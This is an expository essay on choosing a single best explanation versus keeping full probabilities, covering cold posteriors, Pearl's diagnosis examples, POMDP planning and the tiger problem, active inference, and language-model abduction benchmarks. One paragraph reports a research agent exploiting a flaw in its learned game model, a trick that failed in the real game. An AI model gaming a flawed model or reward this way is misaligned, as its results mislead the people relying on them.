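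Later research traced the advantage of cold posteriors largely to faults in the models. An advantage that held even with a correct model would have been a strong argument for something like Good's rule. Aitchison (2021), in *A Statistical Theory of Cold Posteriors in Deep Neural Networks*, pointed to how people build image datasets. Suppose a curator keeps an image only if three people independently give it the same label. If each has probability p of choosing "cat", the image enters the dataset as a cat with probability p³. A network that uses p as the likelihood gives each label too little weight, and cubing the likelihood corrects this. Conditionalizing with the corrected likelihood then gives the cold posterior.

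Izmailov and colleagues (2021), in *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, used a very computationally intensive sampling method to get closer to the true posterior. They found little evidence that networks needed a cold posterior and attributed most of the effect to data augmentation (training on altered copies of each image). Kapoor and colleagues (2022), in *On Uncertainty, Tempering, and Data Augmentation in Bayesian Classification*, explained that augmentation in effect weakens the likelihood, so the network treats clean labels as noisier than they are. A model that let them specify how noisy the labels were matched or beat the cold posterior without raising the posterior to a power. No single cause seems to account for every case, since Noci and colleagues (2021), in *Disentangling the Roles of Curation, Data-Augmentation and the Prior in the Cold Posterior Effect*,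 found that any of the three factors in their title could produce the effect by itself.

A power above 1 therefore helps an agent whose model gives the evidence too little weight, but other models give it too much. In *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models, and a Proposal for Repairing It*, Grünwald and van Ommen (2017) studied regressions that wrongly assumed the same amount of noise in every observation. Ordinary conditionalization fitted the noise and predicted badly, and raising the likelihood to a power below 1 fixed the problem. In Good's rule, that would require a negative bonus, which penalizes a hypothesis for explaining the evidence well.

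## Planning on the single best explanation

An agent can conditionalize perfectly and still act as if its best explanation were certain. Engineers often build agents this way because a plan for one state of the world is much easier to compute than a plan that allows for every state the agent considers possible. Even if its credences are correct and it gives the best explanation no bonus in credence, such an agent can act overconfidently because its plan ignores its credences in the other explanations.

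### Updating and revision

The computer scientist Judea Pearl separated two things that a program can do with the same probabilities and the same evidence. Pearl (1987), in *Distributed Revision of Composite Beliefs*, calls them updating and revision. Updating computes the probability of each variable given the evidence. Revision finds the most probable explanation, which is the single joint assignment to all unobserved variables that has the highest probability given the evidence. (Logicians use the same words differently. According to Friedman and Halpern (1999), in *Modeling Belief in Dynamic Systems. Part II*, their literature has treated "revision" as concerning a world that stays the same and "update" as concerning one that changes.)

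Pearl's example is a circuit whose output is on only if all three inputs are on. Input 1 fails with probability 0.45 and input 3 with probability 0.40, independently of each other. The output is off, and a test shows that input 2 is working, so input 1, input 3 or both must have failed.

| Input 1 | Input 3 | Prior probability | Probability given the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| failed | working | 0.45 × 0.60 = 0.27 | 0.403 |
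| working | failed | 0.55 × 0.40 = 0.22 | 0.328 |
| failed | failed | 0.45 × 0.40 = 0.18 | 0.269 |

Input 3 is working in the most probable explanation but has failed in the other two rows, which have a total probability of 0.597. A technician who relied on revision would leave input 3 alone, while one who relied on updating would conclude that it had probably failed. Picking the more probable value for each input separately doesn't produce a good explanation either. Input 1 has also probably failed, with a probability of 0.672, so this method would choose "both failed", which is the least probable of the three rows.

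The two methods differ in one operation. To decide whether input 3 has failed, updating adds the rows in which the input has failed and compares 0.22 + 0.18 = 0.40 with 0.27. Revision keeps only the largest of those rows and compares 0.22 with 0.27. Pearl's algorithms for larger networks pass messages between neighbouring variables, and his revision algorithm is his updating algorithm with maximization in place of addition.

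The best explanation can change abruptly as evidence changes. In a medical example with four diseases and four symptoms, Pearl's program switches from one complete diagnosis to another when the support for one disease passes about 0.08. If the support falls again, the program switches back at the same point, because it always works out the best explanation from all the evidence. Pearl observes that people often forget the evidence and keep the conclusion, so discrediting the evidence later has little effect. A program that stores only its conclusion has the same weakness.

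The most probable explanation also depends on how many variables the program includes. Pearl imagines a patient who fears a fatal disease and learns from a test that he is 80% likely to be healthy. The patient then imagines ten equally likely things he might do if he is healthy, such as taking a trip to the Bahamas. Each healthy future now has a probability of 8%, so the most probable explanation is that he has the disease, at 20%. Updating still gives an 80% probability that he is healthy. The fixed bonus had a similar fault, since splitting clogs into two kinds changed which hypothesis received it.

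Pearl's remedy is that the program should maximize only over possible causes of the evidence, and among those, only over distinctions that matter to the decision. He admits that "a fairly astute decision maker" has to choose these variables in advance.

Pearl thinks it is reasonable to accept the most probable explanation when it is much more probable than the next best, or when the agent must make a final choice and all mistakes are equally bad, as when a student answers a multiple-choice question. When some mistakes are worse than others, he says the agent should consider expected utility or risk instead. He argued in 1987 that most decisions in artificial intelligence involved small and similar stakes, like reaching for a cereal box that may turn out to be empty. That was a fair description of many programs of the time, but the stakes are higher for a robot near a staircase.

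### What each answer costs to compute

Park and Darwiche (2011) show in *Complexity Results and Approximation Strategies for MAP Explanations* that whether finding a single explanation takes less computation than finding a full set of probabilities depends on the question and on the network. They study Bayesian networks, diagrams with arrows from causes to effects and tables that list the probability of each variable given its direct causes.

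To find the most probable explanation, a program has to search among exponentially many assignments, but it can calculate the probability of any one of them by multiplying a few numbers. To find the probability of one variable, it has to add up the probabilities of exponentially many assignments. A marginal maximum a posteriori (marginal MAP) query combines the two tasks, because the program has to find the most probable values of some chosen variables while adding up over all possible values of the rest. For instance, an engineer might want the most probable combination of faults in a pump without needing to know every unmeasured pressure. With 20 possible faults and 20 unmeasured yes-or-no conditions, a naive program has to compare about a million combinations of faults and add up about a million terms for each.

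| Question | General networks | Singly connected networks |
|---|---|---|
| Most probable explanation | NP-complete | linear time |
| Probability of one variable | PP-complete | linear time |
| Marginal MAP | NP^PP-complete | NP-complete |

The classes in the table apply to yes-or-no versions of the questions, such as "Does any assignment have a probability above a given number?" NP contains problems whose solutions are easy to check. PP contains problems that require counting or adding up solutions, and NP^PP contains searches in which each check is a PP problem. Each class includes the one before it, and computer scientists think any two are very unlikely to be equal. A singly connected network has at most one path between any two variables.

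Choosing one explanation saves little computation in a sparse network. Both updating and revision take linear time in Pearl's singly connected networks, and in other networks the time grows exponentially only with the treewidth, a measure of how densely the variables are interconnected. In a dense network, revision can take much less computation than updating. A search can also stop early with a good assignment, while a sum over assignments may be badly wrong until it covers most of the probability.

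Finding the best explanation in terms of faults alone, a marginal MAP query, is the hardest problem in the table. The program must sum over the other variables before it maximizes over the faults, which rules out many of the shortcuts that make the other two problems manageable. Guaranteeing even an approximate answer within any given factor is NP-hard. Programs commonly find the most probable explanation of everything and then read off the faults, but Park and Darwiche warn that this usually doesn't give the most probable combination of faults. Pearl's daydreaming patient, for example, is ill in the most probable explanation, although he is 80% likely to be healthy. If there are only a few possible faults, the program can avoid this error by trying every combination.

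*Three Modern Roles for Logic in AI* (2020) lists an even harder problem, computing the same-decision probability, which is complete for the complexity class PP^PP. This is the probability that a decision would stay the same after the agent made further observations. An agent would want to know it before it stops collecting evidence, so committing early also spares the agent one of the hardest calculations it could make.

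### Robots that trust the likeliest position

The savings are larger when the agent has to plan. A planner that knows the state of its environment can work out the best action for each state, but an uncertain planner needs a plan for every observation it might make along the way. With three actions and two possible observations, there are 27 plans of two steps and more than 14 million plans of four steps. This kind of problem is a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). Solving one exactly for a fixed number of steps is PSPACE-complete, which puts it among the hardest problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory.

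In *Acting Uncertainty*, Cassandra, Kaelbling and Kurien (1996) formulated robot navigation as a POMDP. Because finding the best plan is intractable in general, they compared several heuristic ways to choose actions, in simulation and on a robot. *Parametric POMDPs for Planning in Continuous State Spaces* describes a common design in which the software that locates the robot keeps a probability distribution over its possible positions, while the software that steers it often assumes that a single position, such as the most likely one, is correct. This assumption can cause serious errors when the uncertainty is large.

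A robot of this kind conditionalizes and keeps its full probability distribution over positions, departing from it only when it chooses an action. If it turns the wrong way, its next sensor reading updates the probability of every position, including those it ignored when it chose the turn. It can therefore recover from a mistake more easily than a program that has deleted the alternatives.

The robot can still choose poorly. Suppose it has a 40% chance of being at junction A, where it should turn left, and a 20% chance of being at each of B, C and D, where it should turn right. A planner that uses the most likely state turns left and is wrong 60% of the time. A planner that uses voting instead adds up the probabilities of the junctions where each action is correct, so it turns right. Voting fixes the error that revision made about input 3, but it still ignores how bad each mistake would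 be. If turning right at A would send the robot down a staircase, turning left might be the better choice.

MIT's *L18*, a lecture on planning with partial information, covers a related shortcut in which the planner assumes it will make the most likely observation. The lecture also contrasts the probability distribution over a robot's current position with its most likely trajectory, which is a most probable explanation over a sequence of time steps. That trajectory can end somewhere other than the most probable position, because several less likely trajectories may all lead to another position.

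### The tiger problem

Kaelbling and colleagues (1998) used a small puzzle to show how a planner should handle uncertainty. An agent faces two closed doors, one of which hides a tiger. Opening the tiger's door brings a penalty of 100, and opening the other door brings a reward of 10. The agent can also listen, which brings a penalty of 1 and correctly locates the tiger 85% of the time. Whenever the agent opens a door, the puzzle restarts with the tiger behind a random door.

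If the agent's credence that a door is safe is q, opening it has an expected value of

10q − 100(1 − q) = 110q − 100.

With no information, q is 0.5 and opening a door is worth −45. After one report that the tiger is on the left, q is 0.85 for the right-hand door, and opening it is worth −6.5. If the agent has only one action left, it should open a door only when q is above 0.90, since it can listen instead and lose just 1. Two matching reports raise q to 0.97, which makes opening the door worth 6.7.

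Suppose the agent has heard one report from the left and has one action remaining. A bonus of c = 0.3 for the better explanation raises the agent's credence that the tiger is on the left to (0.425 + 0.3) / (0.5 + 0.3), or 0.906.

| Agent | Credence it plans with | Value it assigns to opening | Action | Actual expected result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the whole belief state | 0.85 | −6.5 | listens and stops | −1 |
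| Adds a bonus of 0.3 | 0.906 | −0.3 | opens | −6.5 |
| Assumes the most likely state | 1 | 10 | opens | −6.5 |

Any bonus above 0.25 leads to the same mistake. Pearl's advice to accept an explanation that is well ahead of the next best doesn't prevent it either, because 0.85 is well ahead of 0.15. The tiger would do so much harm that the agent needs a larger lead.

The planner that assumes the most likely state will also never choose to listen if listening carries a penalty, because it treats the state as already known. It had a report only because it was given one without a penalty. Otherwise, it would have picked a door at random.

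With two actions left, the gap between the planners grows. Kaelbling and colleagues found that the best policy then never opens a door first, whatever the agent's credence, because opening one would move the tiger and leave the agent with one action and no information about where it is. After one report, listening again and then taking the best action has an expected value of 3.7. A planner that assumes the most likely state immediately opens a door, with an expected value of −6.5, and then opens another at random, with an expected value of −45, for a total of −51.5.

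The agent with the bonus also listens when it has two actions left, because listening is still the best first action at a credence of 0.906. Its overconfidence does no harm until the last action. Looking ahead protects it here much as it protected Maher's agent from a bookmaker, although it doesn't make the credence more accurate.

If the game goes on indefinitely and later rewards count slightly less, the best policy is to keep listening until the agent has heard the tiger two more times on one side than on the other. This takes about 2.7 reports on average, so the agent's average net gain is about 4 per door opened. An agent that always opened a door after one report would have an average net loss of 7.5 per door.

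An agent can follow the best policy without storing any credences. Kaelbling and colleagues reduce the policy to a small graph that tracks only which side is ahead in the reports, and by how many. Inspecting this agent would reveal no number like 0.85, yet it makes the same choices as an agent that uses the whole belief state. The graph has to grow if the reports become less reliable. At 65% reliability, one side would have to be at least four reports ahead before opening a door could be worthwhile.

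The tiger problem also shows how other shortcuts fail. After one report from the left, a planner that assumes it will get the most likely observation expects the next report to come from the left too. With two actions remaining, it values listening at 5.7 instead of the correct 3.7, though it still has a reason to listen.

Another method, called QMDP, weighs every state by its probability but assumes that all uncertainty will disappear after the next action. It therefore compares only immediate penalties in the tiger problem, and it chooses well only because listening has a smaller penalty than opening a door too early. If the agent could also wait without penalty, QMDP would wait forever, because it assumes the tiger's location will be revealed without listening. Delecki and colleagues (2024) note that the method may perform poorly when an agent needs to gather information. They built a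 planner that avoids this approximation and spreads its choices over several actions. In toy problems and an example inspired by driving, it was more robust to errors in its model than planners that didn't spread their choices.

None of these shortcuts makes the planner's credences incoherent. Whether it loses money to a bookmaker depends on how it prices bets. If it prices them by its belief state, an exploiter can't use Lewis's argument to make a sure profit. If it prices them the way it chooses doors, then after one report from the left it will sell a ticket that pays $100 if the tiger is on the right for next to nothing, though the ticket is worth $15. This sale by itself is a bad bet but not a Dutch book, because the planner loses money only if the tiger is on the right, and it probably isn't.

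### One learned model or several

The agent in the tiger problem knows all the rules and is uncertain only about where the tiger is. Many other agents have to learn from experience how their environment works. If such an agent fits one model to its data and plans with that model alone, it has accepted a single explanation of everything it has seen.

Suppose a pump controller has records only of speeds up to 80%, and two models fit those records equally well. Both predict a profit of 6 per day at 80%. At full speed, the first predicts a profit of 10 and the second predicts damage that costs 30. A planner that happened to learn only the first model would choose full speed. If the two models are equally probable, that choice has an expected value of −10. A planner that used both models would stay at 80%.

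The planner with both models can also calculate the value of an experiment. Suppose a brief test reduces the reward by 1 and shows which model is right. After the test, the controller earns 10 or 6 with equal probability, so the test is worth 8 − 1 = 7, which beats staying at 80%. Even if the optimistic model had a probability of 0.9, the test would be worth 8.6, while full speed and 80% would each be worth only 6. A planner with one model is certain of the test's result beforehand, so it expects the test only to reduce its reward by 1.

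In a third method, the agent samples a model according to its current probability, acts on it for a while, updates the probabilities, and samples again. It commits to one explanation at a time, but any plausible explanation can be drawn, so it explores without calculating the value of an experiment. In the pump's case, the first draw would have a one-in-two chance of sending the pump to full speed. Running at full speed would settle the question quickly, but the damage might cost far more than the test.

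Planning with a single model is risky because the planner tends to choose plans whose value the model overestimates. It searches for the plan with the highest predicted value, and a prediction can be high either because the plan is good or because the model is wrong. Researchers call this model exploitation. Suppose a planner compares 100 plans that are all worth exactly 0, and that the model's prediction for each has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. The best-looking plan will have a predicted value of about 2.5 on average. If the planner averages the predictions of five models with independent errors, that falls to about 1.1. Averaging helps less if the models share errors, as they may when they learn from the same data, and it does not reduce an error that all the models make equally.

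In a 2018 paper, David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber trained an agent inside a learned model of a video game in which monsters throw fireballs. The agent found a way of moving that stopped the monsters in the model from firing. The trick depended on a flaw in the model and didn't work in the real game. Making the model's predictions more random made it harder for the agent to exploit such flaws.

In 2011, Marc Deisenroth and Carl Rasmussen built a system called PILCO that averaged its predictions over many plausible models of a machine's dynamics. It learned to swing up and balance a pole on a cart from less than half a minute of experience. In 2018, Kurtland Chua and colleagues used an ensemble of neural networks for a similar purpose. On a simulated running task, their agent matched a leading model-free method with an eighth as much data. In 2020, Ramanan Sekar and colleagues used an ensemble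 to direct exploration, sending their agent where the models' predictions disagreed.

Using several models is not always necessary. DreamerV3, which Danijar Hafner and colleagues described in *Nature* in 2025, learns one model of its environment and practises inside it. With the same settings throughout, it performed well on more than 150 tasks, and it learned to collect diamonds in Minecraft without human examples. The model represents several possible outcomes of an action, but the agent keeps no rival models. This can work partly because the agent keeps collecting experience in the real environment. If it exploits an error in the model, it soon reaches the situation where the model is wrong, and training corrects the error. An agent that has to plan from a fixed set of records can't correct itself this way, and if an agent controls a real pump, the mistakes it would learn from may do too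 much damage.

### An agent that commits to a rule

In *Active inference and artificial reasoning*, Friston, Da Costa and colleagues (2025) built an agent that looks for evidence to distinguish between rival explanations and then commits to one. They used active inference, a framework in which an agent chooses actions both for the outcomes it prefers and for the information it expects to gain.

The agent plays a game with three balls, each of which is red, green or blue. It can look at only one ball at a time. It can also choose a colour and then learn whether the choice was correct. The colour of the centre ball determines which ball has the correct colour: the left one if the centre ball is red, the centre ball itself if it is green, and the right one if it is blue. The agent knows everything about how the game works except this rule. It starts with 81 (3 × 3³) equally probable candidate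 rules. Each names one ball as the cue and specifies which ball each cue colour points to. Two of the 81 are duplicates.

The agent scores each rule by its model evidence, which is the probability of the observed outcomes if that rule is true, averaged over any details the rule leaves open. De Vries (2026) explains in *Active Inference for Physical AI Agents* that the log of the evidence equals the model's accuracy minus its complexity, where complexity measures how far the data moved the model's parameters from their priors. The agent therefore doesn't need to add a separate bonus for simplicity. Since the rules have equal priors, the rule with the best score is also the most probable.

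Before each move, the agent estimates how much the result would change its probabilities for the rules. At first it ignores its preference for correct answers and acts only to learn. It looks at all the balls and chooses a colour on almost every move, since a wrong answer can be as informative as a right one. Its score, correct answers minus wrong ones, tends to fall gradually during this period because there are more ways to be wrong than right.

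The agent commits to the best rule once its log odds against all the others combined pass 16, which is odds of about 8.9 million to one. It then replaces its beliefs about the game with that rule, begins to prefer correct answers, and plans two moves ahead. In the game that Friston and colleagues illustrate, it commits to the true rule at the 18th trial. From then on, it gives three or four right answers and no wrong ones in each trial of six time steps.

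The agent's preferences and planning changed at the same moment as it committed, so this improvement doesn't measure the benefit of committing. A fairer comparison would be with an agent that made the same changes but kept all 81 probabilities. The experiments did show that it helps to look for evidence that separates the rules. Over 64 games, the agent needed an average of 19.4 trials to find the rule and scored an average of 150, compared with 28.5 trials and a score of 89 when it didn't seek information about the rules or the model's parameters. When it didn't seek any information, it failed to find the rule within 64 trials in about half of the games, and its average score was 51.

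Friston and colleagues compare the agent to a scientist who keeps an open mind while collecting data and commits only when the evidence is strong. This is better than assuming the most likely state from the start, because the agent gives every rule its full weight while it decides what to investigate. When it commits, it raises the probability of one rule from about 0.9999999 to 1, which would do almost no harm if the first probability were right.

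The agent's odds can't have been calculated correctly. In one of the 64 games, it committed to a false rule after only six trials. Even allowing for every game having the same true rule, correct odds would produce a mistake in fewer than one in a thousand sets of 64 games. Friston and colleagues acknowledge that an agent can jump to conclusions even with a strict threshold, but they don't explain why this one was so confident. The agent approximates its probabilities, and the approximation may have overstated the evidence. If so, raising the threshold would make mistakes rarer but wouldn't fix the approximation.

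Friston and colleagues don't describe any way for the agent to recover from choosing the wrong rule. The agent stores what it has learned as counts of how often each outcome followed each combination of balls and choice, and when it commits to a rule, it replaces these with counts taken from that rule. They suggest multiplying the new counts by a large number, such as 512, to stop the agent from exploring further. The agent would then need about 512 contrary results for the same combination before it considered the rule's prediction there as likely to be wrong as right. If the counts are left at 1, one contrary result would be enough, but the agent would still correct only one combination at a time and would not return to the other 80 rules.

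The threshold also doesn't depend on how bad a mistake would be. The agent values a correct answer at 2, a wrong one at −6 and no answer at 0. Leaving aside what it might learn, choosing a colour is worthwhile once the agent is more than 75% sure that the colour is correct. It could be that sure long before the odds in favour of any one rule reached millions to one, especially as many rules agree about a particular set of balls. An agent that planned with all its probabilities could start giving correct answers while it was still unsure of the rule.

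Planning with 81 rules takes more computation than planning with one, which is a good reason to commit to a single rule. But the agent can score the rules quickly, and storing 81 scores takes almost no memory. It could plan with the best rule while still scoring the others, and switch when the evidence changed, as Pearl's program does.

Keeping the scores would not help if the true rule were missing from the list. The odds compare each rule only with the other candidates, so a false rule could pass the threshold by fitting the results much better than 80 other false rules. Friston and colleagues say that their way of generating candidates isn't universal, and give as an example of what it misses a cue that determines which other ball is the cue. Their work was inspired by ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark in which an agent has to discover the rules of unfamiliar games. They describe their work as solving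 only a small part of that challenge, because their agent starts with full knowledge of the game except for what counts as a correct answer. De Vries makes a theoretical case for active inference in robots but offers no benchmark comparisons with other methods.

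## How language models choose between explanations

Unlike Friston's agent, which only had to find the right rule among 81 candidates, a language model has to come up with hypotheses as well as judge them, and it can go wrong at either step. If a technician types in the pump's symptoms, the model may suggest a clog, a worn bearing or a failing power supply, even though no engineer listed these causes for it.

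*Wiring the 'Why'* (Salimi, Parnian and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 60 papers, divides abduction into two tasks. In hypothesis generation, a model produces candidate explanations for an observation. In hypothesis selection, it picks the best of several candidates or judges whether a single one is plausible. Researchers have used the word "abduction" for either task, and their results conflict. One survey concluded that language models found abduction easier than deduction or induction, while a later study found that models were good at deduction but struggled with abduction. *Abductive Reasoning with Syllogistic Forms in Large Language Models* (2026) also reports that models generally did worse at abduction than at deduction.

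### Recognizing an explanation and proposing one

ART, a dataset of everyday stories, can test both selecting and generating explanations. Each item has two observations, such as "Ana left her lunch on a park bench" and "When she came back, it was gone". In the selection version, the model chooses which of two events better connects them. In the generation version, it writes the connecting event itself, and a judge compares its answer with a reference.

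*AbductionBench* (Salimi, Doagoye Tehrani and colleagues, 2026) tested eight language models, including GPT-5.6-Luna and Gemini-3.8-Flash, on both selecting and generating explanations. The average score was 84.5% for selection and 38.2% for generation. On e-CARE, a set of questions about causes, the averages were 82.8% and 47.5%.

These figures exaggerate the difference in difficulty. A model that guesses gets half of the two-way choices right and almost none of the open questions. The judge, itself a language model, compares each open answer with a single reference explanation. If the reference is that a dog ate the lunch, the judge may mark "somebody stole it" wrong, although it explains the story just as well. *GEAR* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by scoring a set of hypotheses without reference answers. It measures whether the hypotheses fit the observations, how well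 they extend to new cases and how much they differ from one another.

Choosing between short explanations may not require much reasoning. AbductionBench included Jev, a commercial decision system that returns a choice and a set of probabilities but writes no text. It scored 86.7% on ART and 88% on e-CARE, about as well as the larger language models. On long detective stories it scored 36%, while the best language model scored 73.3%. A high score on short multiple-choice items is therefore weak evidence that a model can weigh many clues against one another.

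### The simplest explanation of invented facts

Sun and Saparov (2025), in *Language Models Do Not Follow Occam's Razor*, tested whether models find simple explanations. Their benchmark, InAbHyD, uses made-up categories so that models can't rely on memorized answers. A program generates a tree of categories, hides some facts about them, and lists observations that the hidden facts would explain.

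In one problem, David and Brian are sorples, every sorple is a dropant, every dropant is a gomper, and Angela is a gomper. David, Brian and Angela are all rainy. The hidden fact is that every gomper is rainy.

Sun and Saparov score each answer in three ways. An answer is weakly correct if it explains all the observations and strongly correct if it matches the hidden facts exactly. Its quality is the average number of observations that each proposed hypothesis helps explain, divided by the same average for the hidden facts.

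| Answer | Weakly correct | Strongly correct | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every gomper is rainy | yes | yes | 1 |
| Every gomper is rainy, and every dropant is rainy | yes | no | 0.83 |
| David is rainy, Brian is rainy, and Angela is rainy | yes | no | 0.33 |

The first experiment tested five models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, on 100 problems of each kind. The models did well when the tree was shallow and the program had hidden one fact. With several hidden facts, adding a second level to the tree reduced accuracy from above 80% to below 50% for every model except GPT-4o, although the average number of hidden facts rose only from 3.0 to 3.5. With four levels, every model explained all the observations at least 20% of the time but seldom found the hidden facts.

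GPT-5.4 and o3, both trained to reason at length, did consistently better than Llama 3 70B. On shallow trees, weak accuracy was often nearly perfect. Strong accuracy was noticeably lower and fell faster as the trees grew.

Every weakly correct answer makes the observations certain, so only the priors can separate these answers. Sun and Saparov justify their quality score by assuming that a theory with fewer axioms has a higher prior. But the rule "every gomper is rainy" goes beyond the observations, while the third answer only repeats them, so by van Fraassen's argument about informative theories, the rule can't be more probable. The third answer explains nothing, but it isn't improbable. The benchmark therefore measures whether models produce good explanations, and a model with accurate credences could still do badly on it.

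Sun and Saparov compared the quality score with human judgment by asking three annotators to choose the best of three answers to each of 100 problems, with instructions to prefer concise answers. The score agreed with the majority choice 79% of the time. This doesn't show that people would value simplicity as highly without those instructions.

Batzoglou (2026) found a similar excess of hypotheses when testing eleven leading models on 600 problems. Each problem contains a general rule that has exceptions, and the model must write a logical formula that picks out the exceptions while keeping them few. Among the models that usually gave valid formulas, the strongest still allowed about 1 to 1.5 unnecessary exceptions per case. GPT-5.4 allowed fewer, but its formulas were unusually long and less often valid. An explanation can be simple because it allows few exceptions or because it is short,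 so a builder who asks a model for "the simplest explanation" should specify which is meant.

### Missing hypotheses and worse choices

Some mistakes on InAbHyD show which step went wrong. If a model answers "every gomper is rainy, and every dropant is rainy", it has found the best hypothesis but failed to discard a redundant one. A model that only repeats the observations hasn't proposed the best hypothesis. Sun and Saparov also found logical errors, such as "all mammals are cats" where the hidden fact was that all cats are mammals, and hypotheses about things that weren't in the problem.

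*LLMs Can See the Smoke but not the Fire* (Steiglechner, Mahler and Lohmann, 2026) distinguishes noticing that something is wrong from working out what it is. Its framework, Elenchos, shows a model a formal system, such as the lambda calculus (a minimal language for defining and applying functions), and a second version whose rules may differ. The model must decide whether the rules have changed and, if so, which changes explain the differences in behaviour. Frontier and mid-tier models often recognized that a system had changed but struggled to identify the change. When several changes interacted, the models frequently found only some of them. Longer reasoning improved results modestly, though Steiglechner and colleagues consider this finding preliminary.

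To notice a change, a model only has to reject the hypothesis that nothing changed. It can do this without knowing what changed, like the pump's engineer when she suspects "something else" but can't yet name the power supply. The results suggest that the models didn't think of the right hypothesis, but the models might also have thought of it and preferred another. A tester could help distinguish these possibilities by including the true change in a list of candidates. If a model picked it from the list, it probably hadn't thought of it before.

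Models' written reasoning also provides some evidence. Salimi and colleagues had a judge score, from 0 to 1, how far three models kept the right hypothesis under consideration. The average was 0.36 when the final answer was right and 0.16 when it was wrong. This comparison is partly circular, since a model that gives the right answer has usually mentioned it in its reasoning. Written reasoning also may not reflect how the model reached its answer. Failed attempts contained a wider variety of hypotheses than successful ones, so producing more candidates is probably not enough to reach the right answer.

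Models seldom replaced their first hypothesis. In one AbductionBench task, a model receives 15 to 25 pieces of evidence about a series of cyberattacks, spread over four to six turns, and names the group responsible after each turn. In 78.5% of the 400 runs, the model named the same group every time. The published accuracies imply that 326 runs began with a wrong answer, and only seven of these ended with the right one.

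Salimi and colleagues conclude that models anchor on the explanation they form from the first evidence. The models may instead have lacked the background knowledge to identify the groups from any amount of evidence. Giving each model all the evidence at once, in a fresh conversation, would help to distinguish these explanations, because a model that had only anchored on its first guess should then do much better. The researchers also switched off the models' built-in reasoning for these runs, or minimized it for Gemini, so the models might do better in ordinary use.

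When models could choose what to ask or measure next, their questions became less relevant as the investigation went on. For Gemini-3.8-Flash, the share of relevant questions fell from 52% to 25%, partly because the longest investigations tended to be the hardest. Diagnosing faults in cloud computing systems is the closest of these tasks to the pump program's job. The best model identified both the faulty component and the type of fault in 10% of cases, and four of the eight models never identified both.

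### Why a fuller story can seem more probable

In a 1983 study, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described a woman called Linda, who was outspoken and had cared deeply about social justice as a student. They found that 85% of participants thought Linda was more likely to be a bank teller and active in the feminist movement than to be a bank teller. This mistake is called the conjunction fallacy. Every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, so the first description can't be more probable than the second.

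A program that scores explanations by likelihood commits the conjunction fallacy when it ranks a worn bearing with a bent shaft above a worn bearing. Suppose a town has 50 bank tellers, ten of whom are active feminists, and a description of a woman named Linda fits three of those ten and two of the other forty. The description has a likelihood of 0.3 if Linda is a feminist bank teller and 0.1 if she is a bank teller, so "feminist bank teller" explains it better. But only three of the five tellers who fit the description are feminists, so "feminist bank teller" is only 60% as probable as "bank teller". A language model that commits the fallacy may therefore be judging how well each answer explains the description when it was asked for a probability.

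The fallacy can have other causes. If a model takes "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who isn't a feminist, the right comparison is three to two, and choosing the feminist bank teller is correct. The Linda problem is also so famous that a model may have learned the usual mistake, or the published correction, from its training data.

Marcel Binz and Eric Schulz reported in 2023 that GPT-3 gave the same wrong answer to the Linda problem as most people. In 2024, Bowen Jiang and colleagues changed logically irrelevant details of such problems, such as names, and concluded that most of the models they tested depended heavily on superficial features. This suggests that familiarity influences the answers, so a correct answer to the original Linda problem reveals little about a model's reasoning. Developers have since replaced the models in both studies.

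Neither study isolates the influence of explanation. A better test would use new descriptions and add different kinds of detail to the shorter story. Adding "feminist" to "bank teller" helps explain Linda's description, while adding "tennis player" doesn't. If a model committed the fallacy only when the added detail helped explain the description, explanation would be a likely cause. If it committed the fallacy with both kinds of detail, it might just tend to choose longer or more detailed answers.

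### Whether explaining a hypothesis raises confidence in it

People tend to become more confident in a hypothesis after explaining how it could be true, as Derek Koehler documented in a 1991 review. Tairan Fu and colleagues found a similar effect in seven language models in 2025. On multiple-choice questions, the models gave their chosen answer a higher probability when they wrote out their reasoning first than when they answered directly. This happened whether the answer was right or wrong.

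Some of the increase in confidence may be justified, because writing out the reasoning can make the answer better. In AbductionBench, writing out the reasoning raised the score of the small model Qwen-3.5-4B from 13.3% to 68% on a task that required chaining premises together. But it lowered GPT-5.6-Luna's score from 76.7% to 64.7% on a task that asked for new explanations, so greater confidence would not be justified there.

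The models in Fu's study also chose which answer to defend, so the test doesn't show what happens when someone asks a model to explain a particular hypothesis. A tester could find out by asking the model to explain how either a clog or a worn bearing, chosen at random, could produce the pump's symptoms, and then to state the probability of each fault. If explaining a fault raised the probability the model gave it, the model would be giving different answers to the same question on the same evidence, and at least one would be wrong.

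### Whether the models reason abductively

Floridi, Morley and colleagues argue in *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?* (2025) that language models only appear to reason abductively. A model learns which words tend to follow which, then generates text from those probabilities. Its training text is full of human explanations, so its output looks like explanation too. A model trained only on astrology would produce explanations that astrologers find plausible. Floridi and colleagues accept that models often choose the best explanation in multiple-choice tests, sometimes nearly as well as people, but attribute this to learned patterns. They also stress that a model doesn't check its explanations against the world.

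The astrology example is weaker than it looks, because a person who had read only astrology would also explain things badly. A statistical mechanism also does not rule out abduction. Floridi and colleagues themselves say that Bayesian networks, which only multiply and compare numbers, in effect perform inference to the best explanation when they find the most probable explanation of a patient's symptoms. Predicting the next word is a language model's task, and the model might do it partly by comparing hypotheses.

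The critics' complaint that language models don't test their explanations is hard to reconcile with their own account of inquiry, in which abduction supplies candidate explanations and induction tests them. The critics write that language models "seem to perform only the first part", which is abduction. A doctor who diagnoses a patient from a written case report has also made an inference, even though she hasn't tested her diagnosis.

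The best evidence against Floridi and colleagues comes from problems that a model can't solve by recalling a familiar explanation. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) reports an experiment in which researchers trained GPT-4o on descriptions of how several invented chatbots behave, without any sample conversations. The model could then correctly name at least one of the chatbots from replies typical of it. The training text had never paired that name with such replies, so the model had to connect them to a description it had read earlier. This is a small success, but it is hard to explain as repeating a common phrase.

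InAbHyD offers similar but limited evidence. Its problems use invented categories, such as "gompers", so models can't rely on facts about them from training data. But when a problem's only hidden fact is a general rule, that rule always concerns the broadest category in the tree, so a model could get the problem right by always generalizing as far as possible. Problems with several hidden facts also require narrower rules, and accuracy is much lower on them.

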